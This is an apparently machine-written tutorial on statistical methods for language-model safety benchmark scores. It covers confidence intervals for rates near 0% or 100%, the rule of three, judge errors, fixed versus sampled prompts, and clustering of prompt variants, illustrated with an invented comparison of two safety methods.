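# Standard errors, clustering and paired comparisons for safety benchmark scores

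## What a safety benchmark score estimates

A safety benchmark is a set of test prompts for measuring how a language model handles harmful requests, and sometimes how it handles harmless requests that sound dangerous. Evaluators usually report the result as a single percentage, which readers use to rank models or to decide whether a new safety method works. A different few hundred prompts of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different percentage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out a standard statistical treatment of this uncertainty for language model tests, a field that had largely ignored how other sciences analyse experiments. The same treatment applies to safety scores, but it is more complicated because the rates are often close to 0% or 100% and many of the prompts are variants of one another.

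### From a response to a rate

An evaluator sends each prompt to the model, and a judge decides whether the response is harmful. The judge can be a person, but is more often another language model with grading instructions, because human graders are expensive. A harmful response scores 1 and any other response scores 0.

The evaluator decides which responses score 1 and which score 0. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated safety judges, people graded responses from 1 (an explicit refusal with an explanation) to 5 (full compliance without reservations), and levels 3 and above counted as harmful. Level 3 is partial compliance, which gives some relevant information with caveats or gaps. An evaluator who counted only levels 4 and 5 would get a lower harmful-response rate from the same responses. The graders judged whether the model complied without considering whether its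 answer would work, so malicious code that fails to run could still count as harmful.

The harmful-response rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers in a way the judge marks as harmful. It is the average of the 0s and 1s. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can also drift off the subject, give a useless reply, or seem to engage but redirect the user (level 2 on the audit's scale).

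The over-refusal rate is the share of prompts in a separate, harmless set that the model wrongly declines. Evaluators need it alongside the harmful-response rate because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts. A model can also do well on one rate and less well on the other. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused harmless requests on sensitive topics but gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

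### The running example: 300 prompts and two methods

The following data set is invented. An evaluator compares two safety methods, A and B, such as two ways of training the same model or two sets of instructions given to it. The evaluator inserts each of 60 harmful questions or tasks, called source requests, into the same 5 templates, which are fixed wordings such as a role-play or a claim of professional need. This makes 300 prompts. The model answers each prompt once under each method, and the same judge scores all 600 responses.

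Of 300 prompts, method A answers 30 harmfully and method B answers 18, so their harmful-response rates are 10% and 6%. Both give harmful answers on 12 prompts, only A does on 18, only B does on 6, and neither does on the remaining 264.

The failures are spread unevenly across the source requests. The table groups the 60 requests by how many of their five prompts drew a harmful answer from each method.

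| Number of source requests | A's harmful answers per request | B's harmful answers per request | A's count minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 2 | +3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four source requests account for 20 of A's 30 harmful answers, and 46 requests never draw a harmful answer from either method. B's rate of harmful answers is 4 percentage points lower than A's, a difference of 12 prompts. Whether this shows that B is safer depends on how much such rates vary by chance and on what "safer" means.

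### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

If the evaluator repeatedly wrote 300 new prompts of the same kind and ran method A on each set, the measured rates would scatter around p, A's rate over all prompts of that kind. The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and p.

For 0/1 scores it has a short formula. A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has the average p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and taking the square root returns it to the scale of the rate:

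standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Since p is unknown, the evaluator uses the measured rate instead. This gives a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90/300) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points, for method A and 1.4 points for method B. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many prompts.

Some evaluators average a judge's graded scores, say from 0 to 1, without first converting them to "harmful" or "harmless". The standard error is then the standard deviation of the scores divided by √n. The formula for 0/1 scores tends to give too large a value. Miller found this mistake in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models, which used the 0/1 formula for fractional scores as well.

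A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. The textbook version, the Wald interval, runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it. It uses 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, and measured rates roughly follow a bell curve when there are many prompts. The interval is 6.6% to 13.4% for method A and 3.3% to 8.7% for method B. The 95% describes the procedure, and nobody can tell from a single interval whether it contains the true rate.

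Coverage is how often the intervals produced by a procedure contain the true value. It can fall well short of the stated 95% when the procedure's assumptions fail. One assumption, that estimates follow a bell curve, becomes doubtful when harmful answers or refusals are very rare. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 reports a harmless-response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%) on requests that break its usage rules and an over-refusal rate of 0.08% (± 0.09%) on harmless ones. The second interval extends below zero, which is impossible for a rate. A Wilson interval avoids this problem.

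The other assumption is that the scores are independent, meaning that learning one score doesn't change the odds for another. When scores move together, each additional prompt adds less information than an independent one would. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives the example of reading tests, where several questions about one passage yield less information than the same number of questions about different passages.

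The running example violates this assumption. If A's scores were independent, with a 10% chance of a harmful answer on every prompt, all five versions of a source request would get harmful answers with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The evaluator would expect 0.0006 such cases among 60 requests, but the table has four. The five prompts made from one request form a cluster, a group that entered the benchmark together and whose scores tend to be correlated. A's standard error of 1.7 points is therefore too small if the aim is to learn about new requests.

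### A sample of prompts, or the whole set

The discussion so far has assumed fresh prompts. Miller makes this assumption explicit by treating a test's questions as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population. The goal is to estimate the average score over that population, so part of the measured rate's error comes from which questions were drawn. Under this assumption, the conclusions should generally also hold for a new benchmark with the same mix of easy and hard questions.

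A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be drawn, even if the model always gives the same answer to a given question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two such models that get 50 and 52 right out of 100 true-or-false questions. The number of right answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 from one set of 100 questions to the next. A two-question lead is well within that, so it is not reliable evidence that the second model is better.

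When only the exact prompts in a benchmark matter, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. Wang mentions a driving-theory test whose questions are public, and a list of important open problems that somebody wants solved. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on language models that sort research abstracts for literature reviews, gives another example. Once a model has classified every abstract for a given review and the right answers are known, the evaluator has the complete population rather than a sample. Anyone who still reports a confidence interval should state which population it refers to. In safety work, the nearest equivalent is an acceptance test, a fixed list of prompts that a model must handle before release. A developer checking whether the model passes that list does not need an error term for other lists.

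One source of chance can remain even with fixed prompts. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one occasion and a harmful answer on the next. Write xᵢ for the chance that method A answers prompt i harmfully. The variance of a score then splits in two:

p(1 − p) = (variance of xᵢ between prompts) + (average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ))

The first term reflects differences in how dangerous the prompts are, and the second reflects randomness in the answers. An evaluator who treats the prompts as a sample needs both terms, while one who treats them as fixed needs only the second.

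Two extreme versions of method A show how much the standard error can depend on whether we repeat the test on the same prompts or draw new ones. If every prompt has the same 10% chance of a harmful answer, the first term is zero and the standard error is 1.7 points in both cases. Now suppose that 30 prompts always draw a harmful answer and the other 270 never do. Repeating the test on the same prompts would return exactly 10% every time, so the fixed-prompt standard error is zero. For new prompts, if they were independent, it would still be 1.7 points. One response per prompt is not enough to distinguish these two versions, since both can produce the same 30 harmful answers.

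The right width for a confidence interval depends on whether the score estimates performance on the benchmark's fixed problems or on new ones. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) shows that several standard interval methods designed for a population remain valid for a fixed benchmark but are wider than necessary, most of all when the model nearly always or nearly never succeeds on each problem. Ye also cites Zhou and colleagues, who pooled repeated runs of coding tests as though each run were an independent trial. The resulting interval was about twice as wide as needed for the fixed problems and about half as wide as needed for new ones.

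Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define "benchmark accuracy" as performance on the fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. Their paper, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, was published by the US standards institute NIST and tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST's web summary, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

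The same could happen to methods A and B. If the evaluator is describing only the 600 recorded responses, B did better, with 18 harmful answers to A's 30, and there is no error to estimate. To claim something about how the two methods tend to behave on these 300 prompts, the evaluator has to allow for randomness in the answers. The strongest claim is that B gives fewer harmful answers to harmful requests of this kind. For that, the evaluator also has to allow for the choice of requests, which means taking the population view and accepting its wider interval.

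For most safety benchmarks, readers care about the population claim, because people who misuse a model may not use the benchmark's wording. Wang takes the same position on tests of ability, arguing that evaluators mostly want to know about the underlying skill and so must count the noise from the choice of questions. Ye accepts the fixed view in more cases, including comparisons of two models on the same published problems. The two positions are compatible as long as whoever reports such a comparison draws conclusions only about those problems.

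### What no interval here covers

None of the intervals in the following sections account for wrong verdicts by the judge or unrepresentative prompts. Adding more prompts of the same kind narrows the interval but corrects neither error, so the interval may be centered on the wrong rate.

Judges can err mostly in one direction. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a method that makes audio-language models refuse harmful requests, human annotators checked 500 of an automated judge's verdicts. The judge had marked 43 safe responses as unsafe and only 3 unsafe responses as safe. In all 43 false alarms, the model clearly refused and then explained the danger or suggested legitimate alternatives. The paper concludes that its reported harmful-response rates are upper bounds and that the method's benefit is, if anything, larger than it looks. The second conclusion holds only if the method draws at least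 as many false alarms as the baseline. In the running example, if 12 of A's 30 harmful verdicts were false alarms and none of B's were, the judge's errors would account for the whole gap between the methods.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found errors in the same direction in a larger set of human labels. The judge's mistakes accounted for part of the reported success of many attacks on models, especially those that try many variations of a prompt and keep the response that looks most harmful. People labelled only responses that one automated judge had flagged, so the labels are better evidence about that judge's false alarms than about harm it missed.

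Scoring the same responses with several judges shows how much the judges disagree, but finding out which of them is right requires outside labels, such as human grades or test items with known answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models score 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Ordinary standard errors leave out this variation. In Messing's simulations, confidence intervals based on them contained the true value less often as the number of prompts grew, because the intervals kept shrinking while the variation from the choice of judge and prompt wording stayed the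 same size.

Unrepresentative prompts are harder to detect from within a benchmark. Authors almost always write, collect or generate safety prompts rather than drawing them at random from everything users might ask, so an interval applies at best to the prompts that the same process could have produced. The 60 source requests of the running example might contain too much chemistry and too little fraud, and all five templates might be tricks that attackers have since abandoned. A and B could then rank in the opposite order on the requests that people actually send, and nobody could tell from the 300 scores.

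## Putting an interval around a rate near 0% or 100%

A model with good safety training may give harmful answers to only a few test prompts in several hundred, or to none. Suppose the evaluator in the running example tries two stricter methods on the same 300 prompts. One produces 3 harmful answers and the other produces none, for harmful-response rates of 1% and 0%. The calculations below treat the prompts as independent, but clustered prompts usually call for wider intervals, even when no answer is harmful.

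### Where the Wald interval breaks down

For an observed rate of 3 out of 300, the standard error is √(0.01 × 0.99/300), or 0.57 percentage points, and the Wald interval runs from −0.13% to 2.13%. Cutting the interval off at zero removes the impossible negative values but leaves the upper end too low.

When 0 of 300 prompts draw a harmful answer, the standard error is √(0 × 1/300) = 0, so the interval has no width. Taken literally, this would mean that 300 prompts were enough to prove that no prompt of this kind could draw a harmful answer.

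Both faults occur because the evaluator uses the measured rate in the formula in place of the true rate. A sample that happens to contain few harmful answers therefore gives both a low rate and a small standard error, and so a narrow interval. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance that 300 prompts draw no harmful answer is 0.999³⁰⁰, or 74%. Each of those samples gives a zero-width interval that misses the true rate, so the nominal 95% interval covers it only 26% of the time.

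Adding prompts improves the Wald interval's coverage less than one would expect. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated this coverage for a true rate of 0.5%. It rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The interval for a sample with exactly one event ends just above 0.5% at 591 trials but just below it at 592, so the intervals from these samples, about 15% of the total, no longer contain the true rate. Coverage drops again at larger sample sizes, to 85.2% at 954 trials and 89.8% at 1,876.

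Textbooks often allow the Wald interval only when np and n(1 − p), the expected numbers of events and non-events, are at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues found such conditions in a sample of 11 popular texts and showed that they are too weak. However large n is, coverage can still fall to about 87% with a minimum of 5 and about 93% with a minimum of 10. An evaluator also can't check the condition, because p is unknown.

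### Deriving the Wilson interval

The Wilson interval avoids the problem caused by substituting the measured rate p̂ for the true rate p in the standard error. It consists of every possible rate p that the score test does not reject. Assuming p is the true rate, the evaluator calculates the standard error from p and rejects p if p̂ is more than 1.96 of these standard errors away.

If a model gives 3 harmful answers in 300, its measured rate is 1%. To check whether 2.5% belongs in the interval, we calculate the standard error at 2.5%, which is √(0.025 × 0.975/300), or 0.90 points. The measured rate is 1.5 points away, or 1.66 standard errors, so 2.5% is inside the interval. The Wald method instead uses the standard error at the measured rate, which is 0.57 points. The same difference is then 2.6 standard errors, so 2.5% is outside the Wald interval.

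To find the ends of the interval, write z for 1.96 and look for the rates that are exactly z standard errors from p̂:

(p̂ − p)² = z²p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying by n and collecting the powers of p gives a quadratic equation:

(n + z²)p² − (2np̂ + z²)p + np̂² = 0

Its two solutions are the limits:

p = [p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 of 300, z² is 3.84 and the equation becomes 303.84p² − 9.84p + 0.03 = 0. The solutions are 0.0034 and 0.0290, so the interval runs from 0.34% to 2.90%.

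For 0 of 300, p̂ is zero and the last term disappears, so the solutions are p = 0 and p = z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/303.84, or 1.26%. The second stricter method therefore gives an interval from 0% to 1.26%.

The Wilson interval reaches further above the measured 1% than below it. Its midpoint is 1.62%, which is (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), where k is the number of harmful answers. This is almost the rate the evaluator would get after adding two invented harmful answers and two invented harmless ones. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) describes the midpoint as a weighted average of the measured rate and one half. With 300 prompts, one half gets a weight of 1.3%, and the weight shrinks as prompts are added. The midpoint shifts toward one half because the standard error is largest at a true rate of 50%. Candidate true rates on the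 side nearer 50% have larger standard errors, so they can be further from the measured rate before the test rejects them.

Agresti and Coull also proposed a shortcut for teaching: add two successes and two failures, then use the Wald formula. For 3 of 300 this gives an interval of 0.21% to 3.07%. For 0 of 300 the upper limit is 1.57%, noticeably higher than Wilson's. Because the shortcut gives wider intervals than Wilson's method, anyone with statistical software has little reason to use it.

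The same calculation works for rates near 100%. Replacing p̂ with 1 − p̂ and p with 1 − p leaves the equation unchanged, so subtracting each limit from 100% gives the interval for the opposite rate. If the other 297 responses were all refusals, the refusal rate is 99%, and the interval of 0.34% to 2.90% for harmful responses becomes 97.10% to 99.66% for refusals. Thomas Santner, in a comment printed with the article by Brown and colleagues, called this symmetry the minimal requirement for such an interval. Without it, two evaluators could draw different conclusions from the same responses because one counted failures and the other counted successes. When some responses are neither harmful nor refusals, the two rates come from different counts and each needs its own interval.

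### The exact and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval still relies on a bell curve to decide what counts as surprising. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, uses the binomial distribution instead. This gives the probability of every possible number of harmful answers when n independent prompts share the same chance p:

P(k harmful answers) = C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n prompts get harmful answers. To find the upper limit for 3 of 300, the evaluator raises p until the chance of seeing 3 or fewer harmful answers falls to 2.5%, which happens at p = 2.89%. For the lower limit, the evaluator lowers p until the chance of seeing 3 or more falls to 2.5%, which happens at p = 0.21%.

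For independent prompts, the exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%. It is usually higher, because harmful answers come in whole numbers. A tail can therefore rarely hold exactly 2.5% of the probability, so the interval is made too wide rather than too narrow. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, notes that methodologists have often judged exact intervals too conservative, but practitioners still use them widely.

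The Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each true rate is before the test. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After k harmful answers in n prompts, the plausibility of each rate p is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. This is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1. The interval usually leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. For 3 harmful answers in 300 prompts, it runs from 0.36% to 2.88%.

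Unlike a 95% confidence interval, a particular 95% Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if the reader accepts the prior. The prior therefore has to be justified. A uniform prior looks odd for a well-trained model because it assigns a 50% probability to the model answering more than half of all harmful requests, but with 300 prompts the data far outweigh this prior.

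The table applies all four methods to the two stricter methods and to methods A and B.

| Harmful answers in 300 | Wald | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.26% | 0% to 1.22% | 0.01% to 1.22% |
| 3 | −0.13% to 2.13% | 0.34% to 2.90% | 0.21% to 2.89% | 0.36% to 2.88% |
| 18 (method B) | 3.3% to 8.7% | 3.8% to 9.3% | 3.6% to 9.3% | 3.8% to 9.3% |
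| 30 (method A) | 6.6% to 13.4% | 7.1% to 13.9% | 6.8% to 14.0% | 7.1% to 13.9% |

For method A, the Wald and Wilson limits differ by half a percentage point at each end. At 3 harmful answers, the measured rate is only 1%, and the Wald upper limit is about three-quarters of a point too low. The other three upper limits are nearly the same.

The Bayesian interval for 0 of 300 cuts 2.5% of the posterior probability off each end, so its lower limit is slightly above zero and it excludes the possibility that the model never answers harmfully. Brown and colleagues met the same problem with a related prior, the Jeffreys prior, and fixed it by setting the lower limit to zero whenever the count is zero, which also works here.

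A real count shows the same pattern as the invented ones. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for that count. The Wilson interval is 0.48% to 3.09%, while the Wald interval has an upper limit of 2.4%.

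### No harmful answers and the rule of three

When no answer is harmful, the evaluator can find the exact upper limit without software. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent prompts all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the rate at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

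p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, whose treatment Kaur credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). With 300 clean prompts, the rule gives an upper bound of 1.00%, and the exact bound is 0.99%.

The table gave 1.22% as the exact upper limit for the same result because it used a two-sided interval. The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the claim that the rate is no higher than the stated value. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% for each end, so its upper limit solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025 and is about 3.69/n. Either limit is legitimate, but an evaluator who reports 1.00% for one model and 1.22% for another makes identical results look different. Evaluators should choose which limit to use before seeing the results, and state the choice in the report.

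One-sided limits also need the exact method. Putting the one-sided value z = 1.645 into the Wilson formula gives a 95% upper limit of 0.89% for 0 of 300. But at a true rate of 0.89%, the chance of seeing 0 of 300 is still 6.8%, more than the 5% a 95% limit should allow. Brown and colleagues note that skew in the binomial distribution can distort one-sided intervals more than two-sided ones, where errors at the two ends partly cancel.

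### How often each interval contains the true rate

Coverage can be calculated directly for any true rate, by adding up the probabilities of all the counts whose intervals contain it. With 300 independent prompts the results are:

| True rate | Wald | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 14% | 86% | 99% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% | 99.6% | 96% |
| 1% | 80% | 97% | 99% | 97% |

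The 86% coverage reflects a known weakness of the Wilson interval. For one harmful answer in 300, the interval's lower limit is 0.059%. If the true rate is slightly below that, only runs with no harmful answers give an interval that contains it. Agresti and Coull traced the dip in coverage to this cause and found that its depth hardly changes with the number of trials. For a nominal 95% interval, coverage at the bottom of the dip is about 84%, and adding prompts only moves the dip closer to zero.

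They considered this tolerable because the affected range is small. With 100 trials, coverage falls below 90% for only 0.2% of possible true rates. That argument is weaker for safety benchmarks, where the true rate may well lie in this range. A better defence is that the misses near zero come from lower limits that are too high, which make the model look worse than it is. Most safety claims depend on the upper limit, and for 0 to 3 harmful answers in 300, Wilson's upper limit is slightly above the exact one.

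The older studies mostly judged intervals by their average performance over many true rates. Agresti and Coull averaged over all rates from 0% to 100%, giving each equal weight:

| Trials | Wald | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Replacing 1.96 with the larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution, a common correction for small samples, raised the Wald figure at 100 trials only to 92.6%. The Wald interval is unreliable mainly because it is centred in the wrong place, not because it is too narrow. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) showed in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* that the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for most rates, is on average shorter than the Wald interval except when the true rate is near 0 or 1.

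Brown and colleagues recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for up to 40 trials. For larger samples they preferred Agresti and Coull's shortcut, mainly because it is easy to remember. They called the exact interval "wastefully conservative". Several statisticians who commented on the article disagreed. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%", and Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is better than too little. Corcoran and Mehta also tested a refined exact interval, which keeps the 95% guarantee but is less conservative than Clopper and Pearson's. In their example with 25 trials, it was shorter than the Wilson interval for true rates below 10% or above 90%. Keeping the guarantee may therefore add very little width at the rates that matter in safety work, if the evaluator's software offers the refined version.

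### The dispute over the central limit theorem

Evaluators of language models have recently had much the same argument. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the Wald interval's bell curve when there are many independent scores. Miller recommends standard errors and Wald intervals based on this theorem for tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using them for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

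Bowyer and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated benchmarks, where they knew the true rate. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of scores with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions each, or 200 sets per size, for a total of 80,000 simulated benchmarks. They calculated intervals by each method at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times with different random numbers.

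At 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate about 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even for small benchmarks, and the exact interval was too wide. The Wald result is close to the 92.2% that Agresti and Coull had calculated, as expected, since both averaged over the same uniform spread of true rates.

That average overstates the coverage to expect on a safety benchmark, because the Wald interval does best at rates well away from 0% and 100%, and most of the true rates in the average are in that range. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other sets of rates, including one centred near 17% and a fixed rate of 95%, but the interval does worse at a harmful-response rate of 1% than at any of these. For an evaluator with a rate that low, the 80% coverage calculated above for 300 prompts is more relevant than 92.5%.

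The experiment also included the bootstrap, which many evaluation programs use for error bars. The evaluator draws 300 scores at random, with replacement, from the 300 recorded ones and calculates the rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these rates form the interval. If all 300 recorded scores are 0, every resampled rate is 0%, so the interval has no width. Even with 3 harmful answers, the interval runs from 0% to only about 2.3%, well short of the 2.9% upper limit that the other methods give. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples each time and still found coverage well below the stated level on small benchmarks.

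They also found both faults in real results. On a 20-question tool-use test from the software company LangChain, some Wald intervals extended beyond the possible range of 0% to 100%, and other Wald intervals and some bootstrap intervals had zero width.

Miller and Bowyer and colleagues agree more than the title of the 2025 paper suggests. Miller's advice applies only when there are many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept that the theorem works well for benchmarks with thousands. For a simple average, Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary, and Bowyer and colleagues show that it can be wrong. They differ over what to do with benchmarks of intermediate size. Miller's own worked example includes the coding benchmark HumanEval, which has only 164 questions. Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size at which the theorem becomes safe, and argue that the better methods are just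 as easy to use and no worse on large benchmarks.

Their argument is convincing for a single rate, but the Wald interval's reliability depends on the expected number of the rarer outcome, and so on the rate as well as the number of questions. In Miller's example, a fictional model scores 83.6% on HumanEval, which means about 27 wrong answers out of 164, and the Wald interval is then tolerable. A safety benchmark with 5,000 prompts and a true harmful-response rate of 0.02% would produce one harmful answer on average. It would produce none 37% of the time, and the Wald interval would again have zero width.

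### What a clean result proves

Developers often report that a model gave no harmful answers on some benchmark. Kaur works out how much such a result can establish, starting with the probability that an unsafe model would pass by luck. Kaur calls this the false-certification probability, and it equals (1 − p)ⁿ, the same expression that gave the rule of three.

StrongREJECT, a public benchmark of harmful requests, has 313 prompts. A model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of such requests would have a 73.1% chance of giving none on it. On AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, the chance would be 59.4%. A run on either benchmark would therefore probably show no harmful answers, even though the same rate could produce a great many in a widely used product. The next table extends the calculation to other benchmark sizes.

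| True rate | 300 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

To have less than a 5% chance of seeing no harmful answers, an evaluator needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1% and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. The 300 prompts in the running example are just enough for the 1% rate. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Zero harmful answers in 520 prompts still gives a one-sided upper limit of 0.57%, or one in 174, and Kaur recommends that developers publish this limit instead of only saying that they saw no harm.

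The chance that a model is unsafe after a clean run depends partly on how likely it was to be unsafe before the test, so a 5% chance of a lucky pass does not mean a 5% chance that the model is unsafe. Kaur separates these two chances by comparing the probability of a clean run at a given harm rate with its probability at half that rate. With 300 prompts, a clean run has a probability of 4.9% at a true rate of 1% and 22.2% at 0.5%, so it multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 4.5. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the probabilities are 74% and 86%. The factor is then only 1.16, so a clean run does little to help an evaluator who is undecided between those two rates.

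In the same comparison, Kaur finds that with 520 prompts, a clean run and a single failure provide equally strong evidence when the higher of the two rates is about 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean run is more informative because harmful answers would have been expected, while below it the single failure is more informative. A clean benchmark result can therefore be informative, contrary to a common view, though the exact crossing point depends on comparing each rate with its half.

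The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds that a model is safe and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. By Kaur's calculation, a run with no failures must then shift the odds by a factor of 100. Meeting that standard takes 915 prompts to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%.

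Evaluators can strengthen a clean result by using a test that better separates safe models from unsafe ones, as well as by using a larger benchmark. Kaur imagines a campaign in which a skilled attacker adapts each attempt to the model's previous replies. If such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 9. If it would still succeed against 90% of unsafe models but also against 85% of safe ones, the factor is only 1.5. These success rates are illustrative, and measuring them would require models already known to be safe or unsafe. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because each attempt depends on the ones before. Entering a 100-prompt campaign into the rule of three as n = 100 would therefore give an unjustified upper limit.

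These figures each describe a single model. Showing that one model is safer than another generally takes many more prompts than putting a useful upper limit on either model's rate.

### Choosing an interval

For an ordinary two-sided interval around a single rate, evaluators should use the Wilson method at every count. It takes no more effort than the Wald interval in standard software, and using it throughout avoids having to decide when a sample is large enough. Alan Agresti and Brent Coull, commenting on the article by Brown and colleagues, also preferred it for statistical practice and reserved their own shortcut for teaching.

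The exact interval is better when a decision requires at least the stated confidence, for example when a developer has promised not to release a model unless its harmful-response rate is shown to be below 1%. It is also better for any one-sided claim, including one based on zero harmful responses, where 3/n approximates the 95% upper limit. A Bayesian interval suits an evaluator who wants to state a probability for the rate itself and is willing to defend a prior. Its lower limit should be zero when the count is zero.

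Whichever method the evaluator chooses, the report should give the number of harmful answers and the number of prompts along with the interval, so that readers can recalculate the interval by another method. For example, the evaluator could write "0 of 300, exact one-sided 95% upper limit 0.99%" rather than "0% harmful".

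## Deciding which prompts belong together

The intervals in the previous section assume that prompts are independent, but the prompts in the running example are not. Before correcting for this, the evaluator has to decide which prompts form a cluster. That decision depends on how the benchmark was built and what the evaluator wants to claim, so the evaluator can make it before running any model.

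### Tracing prompts to their origin

The evaluator starts with the list of prompts and adds a column for each thing that several prompts could have in common:

- the source request behind the prompt
- the template around it
- the document that the prompt quotes or asks about
- the original, if the prompt is a translation or a rewording
- the seed, meaning the example from which a language model generated the prompt

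The next step is to imagine the same authors building the benchmark again by the same process, without reusing any prompts. Prompts that share a value in a column form a cluster if the new benchmark would have new values in that column, and a stratum if it would have the same values as before.

In the running example, a second version of the benchmark would use 60 new source requests, so the five prompts from each request are a cluster. If the evaluator had also labelled each request with a harm type from a company's usage policy, the second version would use the same harm types, so they would be strata. The five templates could be treated as clusters or strata, depending on whether the evaluator cares about other templates.

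Prompts can have several layers of origin. Suppose the evaluator had taken the 60 requests from 15 news reports about crimes, four from each. A second version of the benchmark would start from new reports, so all 20 prompts from one report would form a single cluster, giving 15 clusters instead of 60. Clustering by report already allows for any correlation among the prompts within a report, so the requests would need no further adjustment. The evaluator would cluster by newspaper instead only if a second version would also use different newspapers.

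### Why correlation alone is not a reason to cluster

In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) give economists a rule for when to cluster, based on the study's design. Under this rule, researchers should cluster if they sampled whole groups and left out other groups in the population, or if they assigned the treatment group by group. If neither is true, they should not cluster, however strongly scores within a group are correlated. Many researchers cluster whenever they find such a correlation, which Abadie, Athey and colleagues consider a mistake.

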